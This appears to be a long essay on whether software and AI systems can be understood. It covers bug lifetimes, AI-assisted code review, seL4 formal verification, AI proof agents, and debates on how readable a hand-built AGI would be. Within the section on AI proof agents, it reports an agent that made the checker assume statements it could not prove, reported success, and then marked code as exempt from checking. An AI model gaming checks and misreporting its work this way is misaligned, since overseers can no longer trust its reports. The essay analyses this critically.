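The ages of such bugs can be uncertain, as in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) followed faults from version 2.6.0, released in December 2003, to version 3.0. Some were already present in 2.6.0 and may have dated from as early as January 1999, which could add up to five years to their lifetimes. Others were still present in version 3.0, so their full lifetimes were not yet known.

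*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a newer study of kernel flaws, cites earlier work in which more severe Android flaws lasted longer. It also mentions a finding that code size was the most significant factor in how long defects lasted. If these results hold generally, people do not reliably focus on the code that needs it most, and they examine code less closely as programs grow.

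Code review is the usual way to give new code a second reader. A colleague reads a change before it goes into the program, as Henson did. Researchers have long regarded review as more than a search for bugs. Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study is a standard reference for its role in spreading knowledge through a team, and a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford is titled "Code reviews do not find bugs".

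In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Even at the start of that period, before the company told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, a person commented on only about 39 percent of changes. Reviewers approved about half without comment, and 11 percent had no human review.

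By April 2026, AI tools were writing around 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. This table converts the rounded percentages into numbers of changes for every 100 made before the growth.

| What happened to the change | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
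| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that went in with no human review rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of changes by the end, up from about 19 percent. Comments are an imperfect measure of careful review, since a reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without commenting, or comment only to object to a name.

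He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had fallen and found few. The share of changes that undid earlier ones dropped slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They warn that such measures miss many defects, and that they studied only one company, which had an unusually generous AI budget. Heartbleed would not have shown up in these measures, because nobody noticed any trouble from it for two years.

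The 39 percent is perhaps more informative than the fall to 21 percent, because it dates from when people still wrote most of the company's code. Somebody could have read every line carefully, but most changes have no record of anyone having a question about them.

### What a surviving bug proves

An admirer of hand-written software could still argue that OpenSSL was not opaque. Seggelmann left out a comparison and Henson failed to notice. Once Mehta found the mistake, anyone who knew what the feature was for could understand it in a minute, and a one-line check fixed it. Other programs with the same kind of encryption did not have the bug, because the fault was in OpenSSL's code and not in the published design. The project's records also show who wrote the faulty lines, who approved them, and on what day.

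This seems right for Heartbleed. People could read the code, and once somebody thought to ask what the program would do with a false length, they could predict the answer and trace the fault. People can't do the same with a trained network, because there is no author's intention to check it against and no single missing line to restore.

The reply is weaker for the other bugs. Explaining the OpenBSD flaw takes a few paragraphs, because a reader has to keep in mind at once an unchecked number, an assumption about a list and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Shellshock involved two programs written by people who were not working together, and the first repair missed five related bugs. Both flaws can still be explained, but neither is well described as "a local error". They resemble the problem in R1, where rules that were clear separately could combine in a way nobody intended. They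 also occurred in code that people had kept for decades, whereas half of XCON's rules changed every year.

The examples are also biased toward bugs that somebody managed to understand. If a large program contains mistakes too tangled for any reader to follow, they will go unlisted or appear only as crashes that the maintainers never explain. These examples therefore can't show that all bugs are easy to explain.

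These bugs show that being allowed to read code is a poor guarantee that anyone has understood it. Heartbleed's reviewer missed it, and everyone who examined OpenBSD, one of the more carefully audited systems in the world, missed the flaw there. The makers of a hand-written AGI could look up any line, but that would be of little use until they knew which line to look at. Formal proof can remove some of this uncertainty for some properties, as with the seL4 kernel, because it covers cases that no reader thinks of.

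### When the program acts before anyone finds the bug

Explaining a mistake afterwards is enough when the program mostly waits for people to use it and they can undo the damage. Heartbleed met the first condition but only partly met the second. The repair took one line, but it couldn't protect keys that had already been stolen, so website owners had to replace the certificates that proved their sites' identity. A month after the announcement, only 43 percent of affected sites had done so, and 7 percent of the replacements used the old, possibly stolen keys. In 2019, a search still found about 91,000 devices with the bug.

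The OpenSSL bug took effect only when someone sent the program a message with a false length, and for two years probably few people, if any, knew to do that. The FFmpeg bug likewise took effect only with a video that no ordinary camera would produce. But a program that searches for good ways to reach a goal can, through its own search, reach the rare case that triggers a bug.

Suppose a program buys parts at 100 dollars each. It must order between 20 and 1,000 parts, and it picks the quantity with the lowest total price. It stores the total in a space that holds numbers only up to 65,535, after which the count starts again from zero. For 20 parts the total is 2,000. For 656 parts it should be 65,600, but the program stores 64.

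If a clerk uses this code as a calculator and orders 20 or 50 parts at a time, the mistake could go unnoticed for years, as FFmpeg's bug did. The searching program compares every permitted quantity on its first day and orders 656, because the code gives that quantity the lowest cost. Afterwards the trace is clear, the explanation fits in a sentence, and the programmer needs to change only one line, but the company already has 636 parts it didn't want.

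In this example the mistake at least comes to light quickly, because a wrong order arrives on a lorry and somebody complains. Other errors would be harder to notice. If the program chose slightly worse suppliers every week, its makers might find out only by comparing its choices with what they had meant it to do, and nobody has a complete list of what a general system is meant to do.

The makers could have a person approve every order, or let the program spend only small sums until it had run for a year. A buyer would certainly catch an order of 656 parts for 64 dollars, but she would be much less likely to catch one that was wrong for a reason she had not thought of. The experience of the company's reviewers in 2026 gives some idea of what happens to approval when the number of things to approve triples.

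## seL4: an operating-system kernel proved to meet its specification

The best evidence that a proof can catch flaws that readers miss in a useful program, as they missed the one in OpenBSD, is an operating-system kernel called seL4. The research group in Australia that developed it completed a proof about its code in 2009. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does as little as possible itself and leaves jobs such as controlling a disk to ordinary programs.

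### Proving something about five lines

This function, in the programming language C, returns the larger of two whole numbers.

```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do. Here, it could require the result to be at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If *a* is greater than *b*, the function returns *a*, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise, *b* is at least as large as *a*, and the function returns *b*, which also meets them. These cases cover all of the roughly 18 quintillion pairs of inputs possible on an ordinary computer, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

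The specification needs its third condition. Without it, a function that always returned 2,147,483,647, the largest number of this type, would pass.

A failed proof can also be useful. Anyone who tried to prove that the parts-buying program always stores the true price would have got stuck at 656 parts.

For longer programs, people write proofs with software called a proof assistant. A person works out the argument, and the assistant fills in routine steps and checks every step against the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, which can export a finished proof to a small, separate checker, so nobody has to trust all of Isabelle.

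Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) described the kernel at three levels of detail. One of the kernel's jobs is to choose which thread (a running program, or part of one) gets the processor next.

| Level | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing |
| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first thread that is ready |
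| C code | The same search, with the queues stored as linked records in memory |

A refinement proof shows that the more detailed version of a system does only what the less detailed one allows. The team defined when a state of one version matches a state of the other. They then proved that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a matching state, the other can take a permitted step after which the two still match. So if they match at the start, they always will. One proof connects the C code to the executable specification, and another connects the executable specification to the abstract one.

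Klein and colleagues write that they can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation. That claim is a little too strong for the abstract specification, which allows any ready thread to run next. Predicting which thread will run requires the executable specification.

### What the proof took

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The proof covered about 7,500 lines of the C and left out the code that starts the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says the 200,000 lines of proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high.

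Nobody needs to read the proof, because a computer checks it. A person who wants to know what seL4 does can read the abstract specification, which has 4,900 lines. At ten seconds a line, the time allowed for a Cyc assertion, that would take about 14 hours, though formal logic takes longer to read than an assertion like "every dog is a mammal".

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and methods and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

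By the time the team began to compare the C code with the executable specification, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers had started adapting it to another type of processor. They had found 16 defects. The team found another 144 during the proof, or about one for every sixty lines. Most were simple. For example, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

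The earlier stage of the proof had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Roughly half of them fixed errors in the design, though the proof exposed only the errors that got in the way of something the team was trying to prove.

Much of the effort went into invariants, statements that must be true before and after every kernel operation. One is that if permission exists to send a thread a reply, that thread must be waiting for one. The team proved over 150 invariants, which required showing that no kernel operation broke any of them. XCON's maintainers could not make this kind of check when they changed a rule. OpenBSD's assumption about its list of gaps was an invariant that nobody had stated. A proof would have required somebody to state it, and they would have found that it was false.

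### A rough estimate for a million lines

The proof took 20 person-years for 7,500 lines, or a little over five hours a line at 2,000 hours a year. At that rate, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,700 person-years, more than Lenat and Marcus reported for the whole of Cyc. The figure falls to about 1,500 if we count only the 11 person-years specific to seL4, and to 800 if we use the team's estimate for a second kernel.

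This is only a rough illustration, because the effort of a proof may not grow in proportion to the program's length. A large program may split into parts that hardly affect one another, which people can prove correct separately. If the parts are closely connected, each new feature brings invariants that all the old code has to preserve, and the effort per line goes up.

Adding a system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) that combined several existing ones took the team less than a week of proof work. Later they added a new kind of temporary permission, which changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke many invariants. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. Keeping a program verified while it changed as quickly as XCON would have taken a great deal of work.

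### What proofs have missed

The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, were correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the compiled kernel behaves as its C code requires, along with proofs about security. But a program may still learn a secret from how long another program takes to do something. Sison (2026) describes ongoing work to prove that seL4 prevents such leaks.

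Assumptions like these can fail in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

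One of these was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six cases where it silently produced wrong code. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated this as false. All six mistakes were in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected instructions that exceeded the limit, so these bugs produced no wrong programs.

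Yang and colleagues used six years of processor time to test CompCert and found no mistakes in the part covered by the proof, which rearranges programs to run faster. They found mistakes in that part of every other compiler they tested.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs that run on several computers and have to keep their copies of some data consistent. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they spent more than eight months examining three formally verified systems of this kind and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, the methods for keeping the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right and have many bugs in unverified systems.

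| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Tools that run the proof checker | 3 | A fault could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | A specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice if the network duplicated it |

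Most of the bugs were therefore around the proved code, and few were in the specifications. In a sense, they were all mistakes about what the proof covered. Each server's developers had proved that it worked if the network and disk behaved in a certain way, and then connected it to a network and disk that sometimes didn't. The faulty connecting code was typically a few hundred lines long. The three systems were research prototypes, so the numbers may not be typical of verified software.

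### AI systems that write proofs

Writing proofs is a good task for an unreliable author, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and the author can try again. Language models have improved quickly at this task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 52 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The previous best was 27 percent, by GPT-4, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

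Later that year, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, theorems from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. One of the harder theorems can take an expert days. The model wrote a proof and, if the checker returned an error message, used it to try again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the library's four core modules.

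But people had already decided which theorems to prove and how to state them, which is a large part of designing a proof. Iris has also been public for years, so the model's training data may have included some of the original proofs.

The savings in money are less clear. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) uses another AI system's average cost of 12.60 dollars per problem to estimate that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals would cost between 0.9 and 1.8 million dollars. If a person-year costs 100,000 dollars, the 11 person-years spent on the seL4-specific proof would have cost 1.1 million. On those figures the AI system is no cheaper, though probably a lot faster.

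In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet reports a much larger saving. He used AI agents to write and verify most of a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines in all. For one encryption method, he spent about six hours supervising work that had taken a junior developer six weeks. Allowing for review and preparation, he estimates a twentyfold to fortyfold saving, but calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the code would not fail while running, for example by reading outside its own memory. That would rule out mistakes like Heartbleed, but it is much weaker than what was proved of seL4.

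Philipp also describes an error that the proofs missed. One agent wrote code for SSH, a standard way to connect securely to another computer. SSH makes each encryption key from several inputs in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The checker accepted every proof because nobody had stated the order as something to prove. The connection to OpenSSH, an independently written program, seemed to work until the first encrypted message, which the two programs could not exchange correctly.

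Another agent could not prove some of the required statements, so it inserted a command that made the checker assume them, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it. The agent then began marking sections of code as exempt from checking. Philipp could not ban this altogether because some sections needed the exemption.

The effort required has therefore fallen most for finding a proof once somebody has stated exactly what to prove. A person still has to check that the statement is right and that nobody has weakened it to make the proof work. Some of the other reductions in effort have nothing to do with AI. In the seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts, Gerwin Klein reported that seL4's proofs had gone from covering 13 percent of its Arm platforms to 90 percent in a year, and that one new platform had needed no work from proof specialists.

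### What would the specification of an AGI contain?

The seL4 team could write a specification because people can agree on what a kernel should do. For instance, it should run only threads that are ready, and it should refuse requests from programs that lack permission. People have not agreed on a definition of "understands common sense" or "acts well" that a proof assistant could use.

With Cyc, for example, nobody could have listed every absurd conclusion in advance. A general rule for recognising them would have needed a good deal of common sense, and somebody would have had to check that rule too.

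The 2013 MIRI post quotes a 1993 warning from John Fox that the soundness of formal techniques can "only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" the conditions and hazards a system will meet. Fox thought this was hard enough for closed systems, whose designers can in principle know everything that affects them, and all real systems are to some extent open. A kernel is about as close to closed as a useful program gets, since other programs can affect it only through a fixed set of requests. An AGI would be much more open, because it would have to deal with whatever situations arose.

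Bowen and Hinchey wrote in 1995 that most successful projects had applied formal methods only to critical parts of a system. The formal work covered about a tenth of CICS, an IBM program for processing business transactions that people often cited as a major success. Bowen and Hinchey advised being as formal as possible, "but not more formal".

A defender of hand-written AI can accept all this and reply that narrower properties are still worth proving. The makers of an AGI might not be able to define acting well, but they could try to prove that it never placed an order without a person's approval, or that it always stopped within a second of receiving a certain command. Hand-written programs have an advantage here if every order has to pass through a single place in the code. In a trained network, there may be no identifiable step at which it decides to place an order.

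Even narrow properties need careful wording. Suppose the makers of the parts-buying program proved that it never places an order with a stored total above 10,000 dollars. The order for 656 parts, stored as 64 dollars, satisfies this property, but the supplier still sends a bill for 65,600 dollars. The makers needed to prove something about the true price. To know that, they would have had to realize that the stored price could differ from the true one, and then they would probably have fixed the bug.

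Some narrow properties can be proved without understanding the AI. The seL4 proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are faulty or malicious. If the kernel gives a program no access to the network, the program can't get it by sending the kernel strange requests, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. This applies equally to a hand-written AGI and a trained network, so it is a reason to write the kernel by hand, but not the AI. The proof also doesn't limit what a program does with the access it has, so an AI that is allowed only to send text to one person can still give that person bad advice.

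## Would a hand-built general AI have been understood by anyone?

A verified kernel can limit what an AI can access, but it doesn't make the AI any easier to understand. Whether people could have understood a general AI they wrote by hand depends a great deal on what they would have had to write.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took up this question in a LessWrong post, *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025). He began with Yudkowsky's 2022 remark on Twitter about securing AI against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model past its restrictions. People in the discussion took Yudkowsky to mean that nobody can secure a system made of giant, unreadable matrices (tables of numbers), but that people could have secured some other kind of AI. This confused Byrnes because he didn't know what the other kind would be.

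He asked whether the source code that people wrote for it would include facts such as "tires are usually black".

The code for a hand-built general AI would be enormously long. It would have to say that there are many kinds of tires, that some aren't black, and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Tires are also a tiny part of the world. Byrnes thought it unrealistic that anyone would write all this down. If someone did, he thought, the code's length would make it more or less inscrutable. He referred readers to Liu's history of Cyc.

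If the programmers don't write in facts about tires, their code must describe a way of learning, and the program would find out about tires for itself. That code might be short and clear, but the code that trained GPT-3 was fairly simple too, and GPT-3 is the sort of system Yudkowsky was complaining about. People can't read the 175 billion weights that its training produced.

A program that starts with some written facts and learns the rest doesn't avoid the problem, because either the written part becomes very long or the learned part becomes very large.

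### If people wrote the facts down

Yudkowsky had argued about hand-written knowledge long before with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, most of them from late 2008. After Yudkowsky remarked that Lenat built EURISKO before he "started wasting his life on Cyc", Hanson replied on 1 December 2008 with a post called "I Heart Cyc".

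Hanson agreed with Lenat that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that AI researchers overrate architecture, a program's basic design. He thought Cyc's design choices could be criticized, but that no other collection of knowledge came close to it in size, scope and integration.

Yudkowsky answered with McDermott's test, which replaces all the English names in a program with random symbols. Deep Blue would still play the same chess. He thought Cyc might still count and check simple sets of statements for consistency, but that the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson objected that a person would also lose the ability to hold a conversation if someone replaced every word they spoke or heard.

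Hanson's objection is fair, since a program that answers questions in English has to connect its symbols to English words somewhere. But if Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, the largest readable AI program, people could read it mainly because its names meant something to them. Its readability would then give no reason to expect that a hand-written program with real knowledge would be as easy to read.

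Yudkowsky never proposed to build an AGI by writing facts down. In a post on 7 December, he listed that approach among five ways people persuade themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The others included copying the brain neuron by neuron and running the best available neural network on a very large computer. He also recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems in ways nobody understood. Yudkowsky had told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

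Hanson commented that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. The next day he wrote that he had asked himself at length why he held his view on the first question.

Hanson later compared minds to cities in a 2010 post that the book also includes. The organisation of New York makes its land worth trillions of dollars, but no one understands at a deep level why it works so well. Different people understand different parts, mostly from experience. He thought that cities and minds both work by getting a lot of details right. The comparison is useful here because people built New York and wrote down many of its rules. If an AGI were like that, the people who wrote it might each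 understand only their own part.

Past hand-written systems give each side some support. Most of the rules in the first R1 and about half of those in GARVAN-ES1 handled special cases, while Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with a short search method and about 8,000 patterns. But chess is a closed world with exact rules, and R1's task of configuring computers is much more like the work people do. A general AI would have to handle both kinds of task, so on this evidence, one written entirely by hand seems more likely to be Hanson's mass of details.

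On 6 December 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could produce human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. That prediction has done badly, because engineers have since come much closer to human-level intelligence that way than anyone did by writing assertions. But he had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what people already know, and language models get this knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand.

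### If the program learned them

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky compared his idea of an AI with a human baby, which has a good design and also gets a lot of information from its genes about which patterns to look for. He expected his AI to start with substantially less built-in information and to work out much of the rest as it ran. He was already thinking of a program that learns, so the dispute is about how much of such a program people could understand.

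The people who wrote a general AI by hand would at least have to understand the code that does the learning. Azerbayev (2022) uses "legibility hypothesis" for the claim that the genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence that a human could work out. In his dialogue, Gottfried believes that AGI will require a deep conceptual breakthrough, while Edmund thinks that larger neural networks are the surest path. Even if Gottfried is right, he would know only how the genome builds a mind that can learn about tires, not what a particular mind had learned.

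The learning algorithm might also come from an automated search, leaving the programmer with no idea how it is structured. The LessWrong post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* considers this possibility, but its author thought it unlikely and expected people to design the algorithm by ordinary engineering, working out how it should function, writing code and testing it. If a search found the algorithm first, the AGI's makers would understand neither what it had learned nor how it learned.

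### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg proved that a very general learner cannot be very short (*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, 2006). His proof concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so 010101… has low complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong.

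Legg's theorem is that any predictor *p* able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have complexity of about *n* or more:

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

K(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as *p*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which it guesses every symbol wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later symbol is the opposite of its guess after seeing the symbols so far. Here are three invented predictors and the sequences that defeat them.

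| How the predictor guesses | The sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Guess 0 first, then repeat the last symbol | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| Guess 0 first, then guess the opposite of the last symbol | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 … |
| Guess 0 twice. Then, if the last two symbols match, repeat them; if they differ, guess the opposite of the last | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |

The third predictor can learn both sequences that the others could not, but it fails on a slightly longer pattern. A programmer could add a rule for that pattern, but the new version would fail on another sequence.

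A program can print the defeating sequence with only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above *n*. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least roughly *n*.

Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* is enough. It runs all programs up to length *n* side by side and follows one that has printed the right symbols so far. Some of those programs will stop printing, and the predictor must not wait for them, so it needs to know how many will print forever. This number can have *n* + 1 binary digits and takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and no general method exists for calculating it. The rest of the predictor would fit on a page that a programmer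 could read in a few minutes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. An AGI would only have to cope with our world, not every possible one, and nobody knows how complex a learner that requires.

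The sequences that require a complex predictor are also strange. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate for all large enough *n*. These include every sequence that people could calculate in practice.

That short predictor is too slow to be useful. After seeing 50 symbols, it runs every program of up to 50 binary digits for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. At a billion billion steps a second, its next guess would take about 160,000 years. Legg noted that the theorem still holds for measures of complexity that include running time, so a predictor can't be general, short and fast at once.

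Complexity in this sense measures length and has little to do with clarity. A shelf of well-written manuals is complex, but a person can read it one page at a time. The theorem therefore establishes only that a powerful learner would be long, not that it would be unreadable.

It also doesn't cover what the learner knows about tires, because that information arrives in the data and doesn't count towards the predictor's length. Byrnes's argument that learned knowledge would be hard to read depends on the world being complicated, which is easy to believe but hasn't been proved.

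Legg's other main result is that any consistent formal system able to express such claims has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor proved to do so. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the earlier theorem shows that such a predictor has no short description. Legg estimated the limit at about 1,000 binary digits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. He concluded that people would at some point have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

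This is a limit on proving how much a learner can learn. It leaves room for proofs of narrower properties, like those about seL4.

### Short programs that end up looking like noise

Cole Wyeth had already taken the second half of Byrnes's question further in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025). He examined the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence. He thought a fairly short algorithm probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

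His reasons include Legg's theorem and the experience of deep learning, where simple training code produces complex networks. GPT-style networks can also pick up new patterns from the text they are given, without any change to their weights. Wyeth regards this as the learning that matters after release, and by then the learner is the whole trained model rather than a short program.

His third reason concerns compression. If a file consists of "10" repeated a thousand times, a compression program can use that pattern to replace the file with a short instruction. The same is true of any other regularity, so a file that is as short as possible has no patterns left and looks like random digits. If understanding something means finding a short description of it, then a mind that understood a great deal would look like noise from outside.

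Wyeth described the post as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support, and the compression argument is its most speculative part. The argument applies to a perfectly compressed program, but developers don't have to build one. Lenat kept a readable form of Cyc's knowledge alongside faster forms. Trained networks don't seem to be perfectly compressed either, because researchers have found recognisable concepts inside them.

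Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems, every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. In one commenter's sketch of the proof, the faster programs replace more and more of the calculation with a stored table of answers. Cyc's makers did something similar when they gave it a table of places, as did chess programmers when they added tables of endgames. Although they had written the whole program, they had a reason to move away from the form that was easiest to follow, because the tables made it faster.

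Wyeth doubted that a short starting program would make an AGI safer. He thought safety depends on the program's aim, and that a complicated program with the same aim might be about as safe. He added that a simple program's aim may be no easier to discover. Language models are trained with a simple aim, to assign high probability to the next word, but he doubted that this fully describes what the trained model does.

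### Is it the matrices or the world?

In an earlier post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that matrices have little to do with why systems like GPT-4 are hard to understand. Another kind of program that learned from everything people have written, and predicted the next word as well as GPT-4, would also need to represent an understanding of the whole world that people write about. 1a3orn thought it obvious that this program would be no simpler to read.

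The post also compares matrices with other systems that might support general intelligence. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, which usually makes a system harder to analyse. In a machine with physical artificial neurons, reading the strength of even one connection might be a major task. A matrix is at least a digital file that anyone can copy, inspect and change. By 2023 researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and steered a maze-solving program by changing a single pattern of activity inside it.

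1a3orn compared people who call matrices inscrutable with an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at Tycho Brahe's tables of star and planet positions, which Kepler used to discover his laws. The comparison gives some hope that matrices can be understood, but the planets follow a few simple laws. If the knowledge in a language model doesn't, people who get better at reading the matrices will still find a great many separate facts.

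Stockfish provides a rough test of 1a3orn's claim, because for a time it had two ways to judge the same chess positions: a hand-written evaluation and a neural network added in August 2020. Only the hand-written one came with named reasons for its scores. The game was equally complicated for both, so the form of the program must make some difference to how well people can understand it. 1a3orn could reply that the network was also much stronger, and that the extra strength came from knowledge that the named terms in the hand-written evaluation didn't express. Nobody has written a readable evaluation of equal strength to compare it with.

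Cyc is better evidence for 1a3orn's view. Its main knowledge base contained no giant matrices, yet no one knew all of it, even though it covered far less of the world than GPT-4 does. So the world's complexity probably explains much of why a general AI is hard to understand, and using matrices adds to the difficulty.

### Learned concepts in a known format

Some commenters on Byrnes's post tried to describe the kind of learner Yudkowsky might have had in mind. One suggested a program that stores what it learns as separate concepts, in a format its designers chose and understand. It might have a billion concepts, but people would know what a concept consists of and how the program uses it.

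Here is an invented example of what such a program might store about tires.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Concept | 4410 |
| Usual colour | black (92 percent of sightings) |
| Usual shape | ring |
| Part of | concept 212 |
| Touches | concept 87 |

Nobody has named these concepts, but a reader could guess that 4410 is a tire, 212 a car and 87 a road. An engineer could list everything the program links to cars, find the sightings behind a false belief, or delete the entry and see what changed. By contrast, finding where GPT-3 stores the colour of tires takes research.

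In 2008 a reader of Hanson's blog used an analogy with code-breaking to suggest that people could identify such unnamed concepts. A short coded message may have several sensible meanings, but a long enough one has only one. "G1757 is on G1759" could be about a cat on a mat or a dog on a sofa. If the program also stores the shape of G1757's pupils, that rules out the dog, and every further statement narrows the possibilities. The rules about K7 and Q2 fitted both a world of blocks and an office because there were only three rules. The reader admitted that finding the right meaning might take an enormous amount of computing.

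This defence would keep much of what was good about Cyc without requiring people to write the assertions. It would also have Cyc's problem of size. Reading a billion concepts at ten seconds each would take one person about 1,400 working years. Software could do much of the searching, but somebody would still have to know what to search for.

There is some evidence that developers would give up a readable format for better performance. Stockfish's old evaluation, with its named terms and tuned values, in effect kept learned numbers in a known format, and its developers replaced it with a stronger neural network. An AGI's makers might put safety ahead of performance, but the readable version would have to be good enough for them to turn down a stronger alternative. How much weaker it would be is unknown, because nobody has built a general learner of this kind.

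### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

A defender can also drop the requirement that people be able to read everything the AGI knows. It will understand many things its makers don't, so perhaps they need to read only its goals and how it chooses. Several commenters on Byrnes's post described a design in which one part turns observations into beliefs, another proposes actions, and a formula scores the expected results. The scoring formula could be short even though the beliefs might be opaque.

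This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2008. He told Hanson that an AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and that ensuring its ultimate goals survived every change would require new mathematics. Hanson summarised the plan as a theoretically clean design whose values would be almost provably predictable. Yudkowsky's hope for a designed AGI did not depend on anyone being able to read its knowledge about tires, so Byrnes's question doesn't by itself refute that hope.

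The difficulty is that goals refer to things in the world. Suppose the company with the parts-buying program replaces it with a general AI, and gives it two lines to score a plan:

- Add 1 for each day that the factory has the parts it needs.
- Subtract 1,000 for each person the plan cheats.

Anyone can read these lines, but the AI has learned for itself what counts as cheating and stores the result as concept 88213. Nobody can read the learned part to find out whether the concept includes letting a supplier believe something false. As with K7, a reader can understand the rule without knowing what its symbol stands for.

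The design still has an advantage over a network with no separate place for goals. The makers know that concept 88213 matters more than most others, so before they let the program act, they can test that concept on thousands of cases, which is much less work than checking a billion concepts.

Testing would not be enough if the program then searched for plans with high scores, because the search would go through many cases the makers had not thought to test. It would tend to find plans that cheat people in ways concept 88213 fails to recognise, just as the smaller program found that 656 parts appeared to cost 64 dollars.

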